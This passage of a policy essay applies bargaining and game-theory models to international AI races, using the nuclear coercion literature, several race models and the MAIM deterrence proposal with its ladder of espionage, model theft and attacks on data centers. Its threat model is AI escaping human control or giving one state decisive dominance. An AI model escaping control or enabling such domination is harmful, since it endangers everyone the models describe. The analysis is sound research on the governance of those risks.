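B needs a collapse of the talks to be dangerous, but it doesn't need one to be likely. Raising the chance that a collapse leads to disaster helps B, because it hurts A more than B. When the chance of a collapse after each rejection is small, changing it has little effect on the split, because it affects both sides' willingness to wait in the same proportion.

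In an AI race, though, the two states might keep racing while they negotiate, with some chance of disaster every month even before talks fail. If they are perfectly patient and nothing else can end the race, refusing every offer eventually leads to disaster. B then gets almost everything, even if the monthly danger is tiny.

Impatience weakens this result. If both states discount future gains at a rate r, face a hazard of disaster λ, and get none of the prize until they agree, the split is the same as before except that λ/(r + λ) replaces q. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, B would get about 91 percent of the prize if the hazard were 1 percent a year, and about 59 percent if it were 0.2 percent. B's leverage therefore depends on how large the hazard is relative to the discount rate. Two governments that mainly wanted a deal before an election would split the prize more evenly than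 two that mainly feared an accident.

Real negotiators are unlikely to follow the formula this closely. It assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and can enforce an agreement. A might also refuse a 5 percent share because it found the offer insulting or expected worse offers after giving in once.

### Small threats and repeated payments

B may also want to create danger to get better terms. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2008) models an aggressor that demands concessions from a weaker party by threatening war, when neither side can commit to future actions. The aggressor becomes much more powerful if it can take actions that risk war without making it certain. It can then extract a stream of payments even though carrying out the threat would harm both sides.

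Suppose B threatens to take a step with a 1 percent risk of disaster unless A makes a concession. B would lose 0.10 on average by taking the step, and A would give up as much as 0.19 to prevent it. If A made the same threat, A would lose 0.19 on average by carrying it out, and B would give up no more than 0.10 to prevent it. B can therefore ask for nearly twice what it would lose by carrying out its threat, while A can ask for only about half of what it would lose.

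B can also make the threat smaller. At a risk of 0.1 percent, B would lose 0.01 by carrying it out, and A would concede up to 0.019 to avoid it. If B expected concessions of about that size every year, it would have good reason to carry out the threat once to deter A from refusing in the future. The threat becomes believable because B loses little from each step compared with the concessions it protects.

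Schwarz and Sonin also find that the victim does better by making concessions gradually than all at once, because an aggressor that has already received everything has no reason to stay peaceful. This suggests that in an AI pause, A should spread out B's reward. A could supply chips or reduce trade restrictions in stages, and stop if B resumed the race. B would still have an advantage, but it would have something to lose by repeating the threat.

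### States with less to lose from nuclear war

Scholars have tested whether states with larger nuclear arsenals get their way more often, because no historical data set records how bad two governments thought a catastrophe would be. A state that can destroy more of its rival's weapons, or do more damage in return, might suffer less in a nuclear war than its rival. Its position would then be like that of a state with a partly effective missile defense.

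In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig accepts that nuclear crises are competitions in risk-taking and argues that a state with more warheads than its opponent will run more risk. He tested this on 52 cases of nuclear-armed states facing each other in a crisis, counting each confrontation twice, once from each side. The state with more warheads achieved its basic aims in just over half of its cases, and its opponent in roughly 15 percent. The relationship held when he accounted for conventional military power and how states come to be in nuclear crises.

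Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They study compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change the status quo and threatens force if it refuses. Their data cover 210 such threats between 1918 and 2001. Some threats came from several states at once, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force.

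| Comparison | Nuclear challenger | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat succeeds, all targets | 20% | 32% |
| Threat succeeds, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Threat succeeds, adjusted, target without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challenger makes a show of force | 78% | 74% |

The adjusted figures account for factors such as the stakes, conventional power and the history of conflict between the two states. The 12-point difference in the second row is not statistically significant. If the cases were independent, the raw figures in the first row would be consistent with anything from an average disadvantage of 25 points for nuclear challengers to an average advantage of about 1 point.

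Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no advantage for nuclear challengers when they compared the sizes of the two arsenals, counted partial compliance as success, or allowed some use of force as long as the target suffered fewer than 100 deaths. The last row of the table shows that nuclear states made shows of force about as often as other states. If having less to lose raised their effective resolve, they should have escalated more often.

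The chapter finds little sign that nuclear states make harder demands, which would be one possible explanation for the result. About 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or the target's leadership, the issues that states are usually thought to care about most, compared with 72 percent for other challengers. American threats also failed to free the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 and the embassy hostages in Tehran in 1979, although releasing them would have done little military harm to North Korea or Iran.

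### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a victory. Kroenig takes his crises from the International Crisis Behavior project, a widely used database. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 percent of its crises contain no coercive threat. They give the example of the Congo in 1964, when Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages from rebels. The Soviet Union denounced the operation, so the database counts the crisis as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. But the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union or won any concession from it.

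They also object to counting military victories as successful coercion. Many studies count the Kuwait crisis as an American success because the United States and its allies drove Iraq out in 1991, even though the ultimatum before the war had failed.

Their own data have a different weakness as a test of brinkmanship, because only four of the failed nuclear threats they list were aimed at a state with nuclear weapons. These were three Soviet demands on China, two in 1969 and one in 1979, and India's demand in 2001 that Pakistan suppress terrorist groups. In most of the others, the target could not have answered with a nuclear attack, so there was no shared disaster for the challenger to fear less. When Britain demanded in 1982 that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands, Argentina may simply have doubted that Britain would use nuclear weapons over them.

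*Standoffs* gives a similar explanation. A nuclear attack would bring the attacker sanctions and isolation, and might destroy what it wanted, so targets don't believe it will happen. A state could try to create a risk of accidental war instead, but leaders dislike giving up control. The risk of nuclear war in most of these disputes was therefore very low.

In the bargaining formula, B's extra share is q multiplied by half the difference in cost. If q is almost zero, even a large difference adds almost nothing to B's share. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results could therefore mean that nuclear war was too unlikely for its cost to matter, rather than that the cost never matters. A study limited to the most dangerous crises might find a larger effect, which would fit Kroenig's results. However, there are so few of these crises that a handful of disputed cases could change the result.

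The cases also involve only demands for change. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons can help a state defend itself, because a defender's survival is more likely to be at stake. A state that feared disaster less might similarly be better at refusing demands than at making them. In an AI race it may be unclear which state is making the demand, since each wants the other to stop.

### From arsenals to beliefs

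Evidence on nuclear superiority would be an imperfect guide to how much a state gains from fearing catastrophe less, even if everyone agreed on how to read it. A state that builds more warheads may reduce its own expected losses and increase its rival's, but if B simply stops worrying, A's view of the disaster need not change. A large arsenal also tends to come with wealth, allies and strong conventional forces, and statistical controls can only partly separate their effects from those of the arsenal.

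The arsenals may also be hard to compare during a crisis. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Kroenig considers India the superior side, but neither government could have been very sure how many usable weapons the other had. India kept its forces from crossing the line that divides Kashmir, partly because it feared a nuclear response, and pushed the Pakistani troops back by conventional means.

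Nuclear disputes and AI races differ most in how the danger arises. In the disputes Sechser and Fuhrmann studied, a leader usually had to take an unusual step to create a risk of nuclear war, and most preferred not to. A state in an AI race may create risk just by continuing to train and release more capable systems. If so, q could be well above zero even if nobody makes a threat, and a difference in fear would matter more than the nuclear record suggests. This depends on both governments believing the danger is real. If B believes q is zero, it has nothing to lose from a breakdown, but A has leverage to lose only if it believes otherwise.

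Differences in belief can also be much larger than differences in arsenals. Kennedy and Ellsberg disagreed greatly about the risk of war over Cuba, although both were considering the same Soviet and American arsenals.

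## AI races in which backing down does not remove the danger

When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, the danger fell for both superpowers. A state that backs down in an AI race by stopping its own project reduces the danger less, because its rival's project continues and may still end in loss of control.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar problem when they feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere (Polborn 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*). Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind. But if the atmosphere could burn, a German bomb would ignite it as surely as an American one, so abandoning the American project would not have removed the danger. Compton later decided that he would stop only if the chance of ignition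 was above about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy" because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had picked the right model.

### One racer or two

Let q1 be the probability of catastrophe if only one state races, and q2 the probability if both do. Holding out now means racing, and backing down means pausing. If one state races alone and avoids catastrophe, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected gain is zero. If neither races, nothing changes. A state that puts the harm from catastrophe at d has these expected payoffs:

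| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **State races** | −q2d | (1 − q1) − q1d |
| **State pauses** | −(1 − q1) − q1d | 0 |

Against a racing rival, the state does better to race if −q2d is greater than −(1 − q1) − q1d. This simplifies to

d < (1 − q1)/(q2 − q1).

Joining the race gives the state an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat, but raises the risk of catastrophe by q2 − q1. If that increase is small, even a very fearful state will join.

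Against a pausing rival, the state does better to race if (1 − q1) − q1d is above zero, or

d < (1 − q1)/q1.

Equivalently, q1 must be below 1/(1 + d), which is 5 percent for A and about 9.1 percent for B. These are the same 1 in 20 and 1 in 11 gambles that made them indifferent in the original example.

If q1 is zero, pausing ends the danger and the game is the one-shot contest described earlier. As q1 rises, chicken becomes harder to sustain. A state in a game of chicken wants to race if its rival pauses and to pause if its rival races, so its d must lie between the two limits:

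(1 − q1)/(q2 − q1) < d < (1 − q1)/q1.

There is room between the two limits only if q2 is more than twice q1, meaning that the second racer adds more danger than the first did. If q2 is less than twice q1, the limits change places and a state between them wants to do whatever its rival does, so two such states are in a stag hunt.

An AI race is chicken only if competition itself makes the projects more dangerous, perhaps because a state without a rival would take longer over its safety tests. Two separate dangers are not enough. If each project independently has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, just short of double. The combined chance is less than double at any level of risk.

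### What lower fear wins

In the next table, q2 is 20 percent and q1 varies. The table also adds C, a nearly fearless state that puts the harm at only 3. A state that "does the opposite" races if its rival pauses and pauses if its rival races. The numbers, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.

| q1 | Races against a racer if d is below | Races against a pauser if d is below | A (d = 19) | B (d = 10) | C (d = 3) |
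|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 | 24 | Does the opposite | Does the opposite | Always races |
| 7% | 7.2 | 13.3 | Always pauses | Does the opposite | Always races |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Always pauses | Always pauses | Always races |
| 15% | 17 | 5.7 | Always pauses | Matches its rival | Always races |
| 20% | No limit | 4 | Matches its rival | Matches its rival | Always races |

Putting A against each of the others gives these outcomes:

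| q1 | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Chicken: either may race alone | C races alone |
| 7% | B races alone | C races alone |
| 10% | Both pause | C races alone |
| 15% | Both pause | C races alone |
| 20% | Both pause or both race | Both race |

B's lower fear is decisive only when q1 is between 5 and 9.1 percent. Below that range, A would also race against a pausing rival, so either state might win. Above it, B could race for the prize unopposed but considers it too dangerous. At a q1 of 10 percent, for example, racing alone would be worth −0.10 to B.

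C keeps its advantage much longer, up to a q1 of about 15.6 percent, but pausing protects A less as q1 rises. At a q1 of 4 percent, A expects to lose 1.72 if it pauses while C races, and 3.80 if it races too. At 15 percent, pausing saves A only 0.10. At 20 percent, A would expect to lose 4.60 by pausing, so it races too. C then has the same even chance as A and expects to lose 0.60. If C had feared catastrophe as much as B does, the two states could have paused together and lost nothing.

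The danger a second racer adds can matter more than the danger from the first. If the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent whether one state races (q1) or both do (q2), pausing would not protect A. So when B races, A joins, and B expects to lose 0.70. If q2 is instead above about 11.9 percent, with q1 and B's fear of catastrophe unchanged, A pauses and B expects to gain 0.23.

B may also be able to win concessions in return for not racing. At a q1 of 7 percent, A expects to lose 2.26 if B races alone, so it would rather hand over the whole prize peacefully and lose 1. B would accept any concession worth more than 0.23. Its threat to race is credible because it would race if A refused. At 10 percent it would not, so A could ignore the threat. Such a deal also requires A to have something valuable to offer that can be obtained without building dangerous AI.

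A mistaken belief harms B more here than in the war of attrition, because winning no longer makes B safe. If B would really lose 19 in a catastrophe, then racing alone at a q1 of 7 percent is worth −0.40 to B. Had B known the truth, both states would have paused. The mistake leaves B worse off whenever q1 is between 5 and 9.1 percent, which is the whole range in which the mistake is sure to win B the race.

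### When the second racer adds no danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal work on AI races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI and may skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams, greater enmity between them, and more information about each other's progress can each make a disaster more likely. Only the winning team's safety choice determines whether there is a disaster. Several later models also assume that one system determines the outcome, which keeps q1 and q2 close together.

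*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent its creation, so two states racing are no more dangerous than one. A state then always races if its rival does, however likely catastrophe is. But both sides can pause together if the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(1 + d), which makes the game a stag hunt.

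The post partly replies to a commentator's claim that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. For someone who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is only 10 percent. That seems right, but the post uses the same d for both sides. If q1 and q2 are both 7 percent, A is in a stag hunt and B is not. A would keep an agreement to pause as long as B did, but B would break it. A would then race as well, so B's lower fear destroys the agreement without benefiting B.

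In a reply below the post, its author accepts that the result could change if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom. Pausing might then be the only stable outcome, as it is for A and B when q1 is 10 percent and q2 is 20 percent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, presents a model with much the same structure. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If either country accelerates, both face an expected loss from catastrophe, and this loss is the same whether one or both accelerate, so q1 again equals q2.

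Suppose that accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. If winning is worth 2 more than losing, this gain is worth 0.6. If acceleration also carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is 0.95 for A, which fears catastrophe more, and 0.50 for B. A would rather both stayed at the baseline pace, but B accelerates whatever A does. A then has to follow, because holding back would not remove the risk B has created. Their chances of winning are again even, and B is 0.50 worse off than if neither had accelerated.

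Abraham and colleagues find that chicken could arise in their model only under odd conditions, such as a cautious country being more likely to come first. This is because they assume that a second accelerating country adds no risk. They acknowledge that the game would change if the second country did add risk, or if the two countries perceived the danger differently. In this example, chicken would require the first country's acceleration to cause each state a loss of less than 0.6 and the second country's to add more than 0.6, so the second racer must again add more danger than the first.

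In their longer version, A has some hope of holding B back, because the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, and these returns may be higher at the slower pace. B gains only 0.10 by accelerating, the difference between 0.60 and 0.50. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, an extra return of about 0.011 a round would keep B at the baseline pace. If the chance is 50 percent, the extra return has to be 0.10. So a modest reward might restrain a less fearful state while AGI seems distant but fail as it gets closer.

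### A cost that cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, when both states are already racing and each must decide whether to deploy its system before the other does. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability p, the system is safe and the winner gets a prize V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

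- pV − (1 − p)D − I for the state that deploys first
- −(1 − p)D for the other.

The term containing D appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them, and deploying first is better whenever pV is larger than I. Tan concludes that even an extremely damaging catastrophe would not deter either side. The Lowy Institute published a short version for general readers, which explains that the risk of extinction is shared but only the winner gains supremacy.

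Tan gives both states the same cost D and leaves unequal costs to later work, but his equations can also be applied to unequal costs. Each state compares two of its own payoffs, and its own D appears in both. D therefore cancels out and doesn't affect which payoff is larger, even if it is 19 for A and 10 for B. The table uses a prize of 1, an 85 percent chance of safe deployment and a deployment cost of 0.1.

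| | A (D = 19) | B (D = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −2.10 | −0.75 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −2.85 | −1.50 |
| Gain from deploying first | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Smallest prize worth deploying for, with a rival | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Smallest prize worth deploying for, without a rival | 3.47 | 1.88 |

Both states are equally eager to deploy, so B gains no leverage from fearing catastrophe less. Its lower fear matters only in the last row. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes that are large enough to justify deploying against a rival but too small to justify deploying without one. In this range, a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The range is wider for A, which fears catastrophe more, but the additional fear does not change what A does.

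A state may fear a disaster less because it thinks the disaster would be less severe or because it thinks one is less likely. In the model, perceived severity does not affect whether a state wants to deploy first. Perceived likelihood does, because the state collects the prize only if the system is safe, but the effect is weak. For a prize of 1, a state would stop wanting to deploy first only if it thought its chance of success was below 10 percent.

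Tan expects a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", to do little to slow such a race, since the winner would still take everything. In his equations, making B fear catastrophe as much as A does would leave B's gain from deploying first at 0.75. Sharing the prize would do more, because neither state would gain by deploying first if the loser were sure of about 44 percent of it. That share is the same for A and B, whereas in the bargaining model B got a larger share because it feared catastrophe less.

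Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back avoids the disaster. There, D appears only in the payoff from striking first, so a larger D makes a state more reluctant to strike. With the numbers above, the limits would be those in the last row of the table, and a prize of 2.5 would tempt B but not A.

The cancellation is exact only if holding back does not improve safety. In Tan's model, more time for research makes a system safer, but his comparison assumes that the rival will deploy a system no safer than one's own would have been. Suppose the rival would need longer, which would raise its chance of success from 85 to 90 percent. A's loss from letting B go first would fall from 2.85 to 1.90, which is less than the 2.10 A would lose by deploying. B's loss from letting A go first would fall only to 1.00, which is still more than the 0.75 B would lose by deploying,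 so A waits and B takes the prize. Any increase in the rival's chance of success of between about 3.9 and 7.5 percentage points has this effect, so a small change to the model can make lower fear decisive again.

Fear can also push a state toward deploying first. If each state believes that its own system has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent, each will also expect going first to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Tan calls this extra reason to deploy the "saviour premium". It is worth 0.95 to A, the more fearful state, and 0.50 to B, so A is now more eager to deploy. He says the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their own projects in this way. A government that distrusted its rival's engineers could reason similarly.

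### Matching the most reckless state

In the models so far, a state either races or doesn't. Polborn, by contrast, lets each player choose how much to restrain its technology. Less restraint makes the technology more powerful but could push it past an unknown point at which it destroys everyone. That point is the same for all players, so the danger depends entirely on the player who shows the least restraint.

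A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival still faces the full danger created by that rival. It can relax its own restrictions to that rival's level without adding risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. So in any equilibrium without randomizing, all players choose the same level of restraint, however differently they value the prize. With two players, each has an even chance of winning.

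The most eager player alone determines which levels are stable. At a given level, it has to decide whether to go a little further for a better chance of winning, at the cost of extra risk. If even this player would rather not, nobody else will. Polborn sets the payoff from losing safely at 0 and from catastrophe at −1. Let v be the most eager player's payoff from winning, and let α measure how strongly an advantage in power affects who wins. When risk rises in proportion to the power of the technology, the safest equilibrium for two players has a probability of catastrophe of

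1/(1 + 4(1 + v/2)/(αv)).

With α at 3, a player whose technology is 10 percent more powerful than its rival's wins about 57 percent of the time. If both players have a v of 0.1, the formula gives a 6.7 percent risk of catastrophe. Raising only one player's v to 0.5 increases the risk to 23.1 percent. This more than triples the danger for both players, yet the eager player still wins only half of the contests that avoid catastrophe.

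In the running example, losing is 2 worse than winning, and catastrophe is worse than losing by 18 for A and 9 for B. On Polborn's scale, v is therefore about 0.11 for A and 0.22 for B. Two states like A would run a 7.3 percent risk of catastrophe. If B replaces one of them, the risk rises to 13.0 percent, and A's expected loss rises from 1.39 to 2.48. B's expected loss is 1.30, but by its own estimate of the harm, it would be only 0.73 if both states kept to the lower risk. B would be better off if it could bind itself to act as though it feared catastrophe as much as A does.

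These are the best outcomes, but complete recklessness by everyone is also always an equilibrium, because no single player can then make the world safer by holding back. It may be the only equilibrium if a small advantage nearly always decides the winner. When α is 30 and v is 0.1, even the safest equilibrium carries a risk of about 42 percent. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn finds that a third competitor would reduce the danger slightly, because being a little more reckless is less likely to beat two rivals than one.

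The matching result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that loosening restrictions costs nothing, whereas a state that wants a more powerful system may have to pay for more computing power. Polborn accepts that if each step were costly, a player with much less interest in winning might stop short of the others, which would give the more eager player better odds. The second is that disaster strikes at the same point for every player. This fits a physical danger like a burning atmosphere, but two countries might build AI systems that fail for different reasons. A would then add a new danger by matching B, and might choose to stay behind.

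### Leaders and laggards

Roussel and colleagues sort AI races into four worlds. In Subversion, only the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race, as in a stag hunt. A state that pauses in this model may still win, but more slowly and without risk.

If both states race, the chance of catastrophe (q2) is 15 percent. If only one races, catastrophe is possible only if that state wins, and its chance is q1. Between equally capable rivals, with the low level of technological uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' first example, the lone racer wins about 82 percent of the time. That makes q1 about 12.3 percent, far more than half of q2, so there is no game of chicken. If the lone racer is a laggard with only a 10 percent chance of winning an equal contest, it wins about a third of the time, and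 q1 is only about 5 percent. Subversion appears in this case because a second racer adds more danger than the first.

As in Tan's model, each of Roussel and colleagues' thresholds depends only on the choosing state's cost, so their formulas still work when the two states have different costs. When the winner takes everything, their scale sets a safe loss at 0 and a safe win at 1, which makes the cost 9 for A, 4.5 for B and 1 for C. Suppose the leader would win 75 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

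| Leader | Laggard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Both pause |
| B | A | Both pause |
| A | C | C races alone |
| C | A | Both pause or both race |

The difference between A and B changes nothing, whichever of them is ahead. C benefits from its lower fear only when it is behind, because racing while A pauses raises its chance of winning from 25 to about 60 percent. When C leads, it is likely to win safely without racing, so it has no reason to race unless A does. If C raced regardless, A would race too.

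With equal costs, Subversion would require a leader with at least about a 79 percent chance, so it would be impossible at this 75 percent lead. A large difference in fear can therefore make one state race alone where unequal capability would not be enough. Between equally capable states, the racing state's cost has to be below about 1.6 and the pausing state's above about 8.9. A and C just meet that condition, but A and B fall far short of it.

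Even C's advantage is fragile. Roussel and colleagues find that doubling the technological uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances. C would no longer race against an equal rival that pauses, and both states would pause. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs about the cost of catastrophe to affect whether a moratorium is rational, but leave that question to future work.

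### What the winner does after its rival pauses

Nobody has measured q1 or q2, so their values in each model are assumptions. If the first superintelligence could stop all others, q1 and q2 might be nearly equal. But Roussel and colleagues point out that a state that loses the race might go on to build its own system, which would add to the danger. A close contest might also make both projects less careful.

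A pause by one state could reduce that pressure. Tan argues that a leader could weigh the danger as though it had no competitor if it could verify that its rival was far from deploying. Polborn likewise finds that a single developer would choose a safer level than two competitors. Suppose q2 is 20 percent and B would run the same risk racing alone. A would lose 4.60 by pausing and 3.80 by racing, so it would race. If B instead slowed down after A paused, and q1 fell to 4 percent, A would lose only 1.72 by pausing, so pausing would be better for A even if B won.

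Verification can also make the end of a race more dangerous. Tan warns that a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may launch an unsafe system first, because it expects to lose everything otherwise. It might also attack the rival's project. Mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium in the model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026).

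A's decision therefore depends on how careful it expects B to be after winning. With q2 at 20 percent, A will pause only if it thinks B would run a risk below about 15.6 percent when racing alone. A reputation for low fear always helped a state in Powell's model, but here B could lose the prize if A concludes that a government so relaxed about catastrophe will neglect safety once it has won. B might have a better chance of persuading A to pause by letting A's inspectors into its laboratories than by telling A there is nothing to worry about.

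## When the threat is sabotage or war: greater fear as a source of resolve

In the races described so far, a state that fears its rival's AI project can either race too or let the rival go ahead. But it could also try to stop the project by hacking the rival's data centers or even bombing them. The shared disaster is then war, and fear of AI can make a state more willing to risk it.

### How the advantage changes sides

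Suppose A demands that B shut down its AI project and begins to sabotage it. A holds out by continuing the sabotage and backs down by letting the project run. B holds out by continuing the project. If neither gives way, the sabotage may lead to a war in which each would lose 39. With w = s = 1 for both, Powell's formula gives each a resolve of 2/40, or 5 percent.

A's fear of AI now adds to s, its cost of backing down. If A believes that B's project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a further loss of 100, then letting the project run costs A an extra 10 on average. Its s rises from 1 to 11, and its resolve becomes

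(1 + 11)/(1 + 39) = 30 percent.

B sees no danger in its own project and stays at 5 percent. These numbers are again only illustrations, and a smaller loss would also produce the reversal. A further loss of 19, the loss A assigned to a catastrophe in earlier sections, would still bring A to almost 10 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe from B's project, as A sees it | A's cost of backing down | A's resolve |
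|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 2% | 3 | 10% |
| 5% | 6 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 11 | 30% |
| 20% | 21 | 55% |
| 38% | 39 | 100% |

In the last row, A considers war no worse than letting the project run.

B can narrow the gap by caring more about its project. If keeping it were worth 5 to B instead of 1, B's resolve would be 6/44, or 13.6 percent. Lower fear raises B's resolve much less. If B thought its project carried an expected loss of 1, winning would be worth nothing to it, and its resolve would be 1/39, or 2.6 percent. Losing that fear entirely would raise B's resolve only to 5 percent, while A's resolve keeps rising as its fear grows.

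A government that worries about AI may also worry more than others about war, which would lower its resolve. If A put the harm from war at 78 instead of 39, its resolve would fall from 30 to about 15 percent. But if A were twice as afraid of both disasters, its resolve would only fall to about 28 percent. Its resolve depends mainly on how bad it thinks an AI catastrophe would be compared with a war.

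### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff built on threats of this kind, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each major power threatens to sabotage any rival project that could give its owner lasting dominance. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They think a state that tried this at full speed would probably lose control of it.

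They give two reasons for a rival to act: a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and a state that keeps control may be able to dominate or destroy its rivals. Because of the second reason, even a state with no fear of losing control can have high resolve. If A saw a 50 percent chance that B's success would lead to domination, with a further loss of 20, A's s would again be 11 and its resolve 30 percent.

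B may have the same fear about A's project. If A demanded that B stop while A carried on, B's resolve could also reach 30 percent, and A would have no advantage. A is in a stronger position if it can assure B that both projects will stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues set out the threats as a ladder of escalation.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on staff and facilities |
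| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

The lowest steps carry little risk of war. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so B may not notice covert sabotage. But sabotage that B doesn't notice can only slow B down, because it gives B no reason to concede. The risk that neither state controls comes mostly from the later steps. If a power plant fails after a cyberattack, B has to guess, perhaps quickly, whether this is a limited warning or the start of a larger attack. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each step means and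 to build data centers far from cities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

That may change if developers improve their security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable. The threat might also not be credible. If a missile strike carried a 35 percent risk of war, A would not launch one even with a resolve of 30 percent, and B could ignore the threat if it knew this.

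The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could still retaliate. Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the loser of an AI race could not retaliate, because the winner would dominate it completely. MAIM avoids this problem by having the threatened state attack before the project is finished. This also pressures the state to act early, while it still can.

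Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make some officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If A believes this about B, A's case falls in the lower half of the table above, so B's reputation for low fear strengthens A's resolve. If B let in inspectors who persuaded A that the chance of catastrophe was 1 percent rather than 10 percent, A's resolve would drop to 7.5 percent.

### Why a rival might risk war

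In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman explain why a government might risk war with a nuclear power over a computing project. They start from the same assumption as advocates of an American race to superintelligence, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would have to overcome other states' nuclear deterrents, so China and Russia would have reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival.

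A full nuclear war would be just as bad for rivals of the United States. But they might expect an attack with cyber, conventional or possibly tactical nuclear weapons to stay limited, since the United States would also want to avoid a full nuclear war. An uncertain risk of escalation could then seem better than a permanent loss of security. Katzke and Futerman add that having non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because such options seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict.

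Secrecy doesn't solve the problem for the leading state. If spies can get into its project, rivals can steal its research and keep up. If they can't, rivals may attack, and a project concentrated in a few secure sites is easier to hit. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would mean, if it could mislead them about its progress, or if they thought they had a good enough chance of winning the race.

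The third condition helps only with fear of domination. A state that expects to win has less reason to worry about living under its rival's power, but it still has a reason to stop the rival's project if it thinks that project could escape all human control.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that governments would act. They note that superintelligence is still theoretical and that leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

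A's resolve could therefore rise suddenly. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at zero has a resolve of 5 percent, and one alarming discovery could raise that to 30 percent. After watching A tolerate its project for years, B might not notice the change.

This also creates a difficulty for people who want governments to take AI risk seriously. Warning both governments might make each more careful with its own project but also more willing to attack the other's. The newsletter Import AI (2025) answers the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI", in a discussion of Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

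### Seeing the project and drawing the line

A state has to recognize a dangerous project before it can threaten it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could do this reliably. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on new algorithms, which are harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than American ones. Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could come too fast for spies to report, and that development takes place in many laboratories at once. He adds that the spying itself may cause a crisis, since a rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

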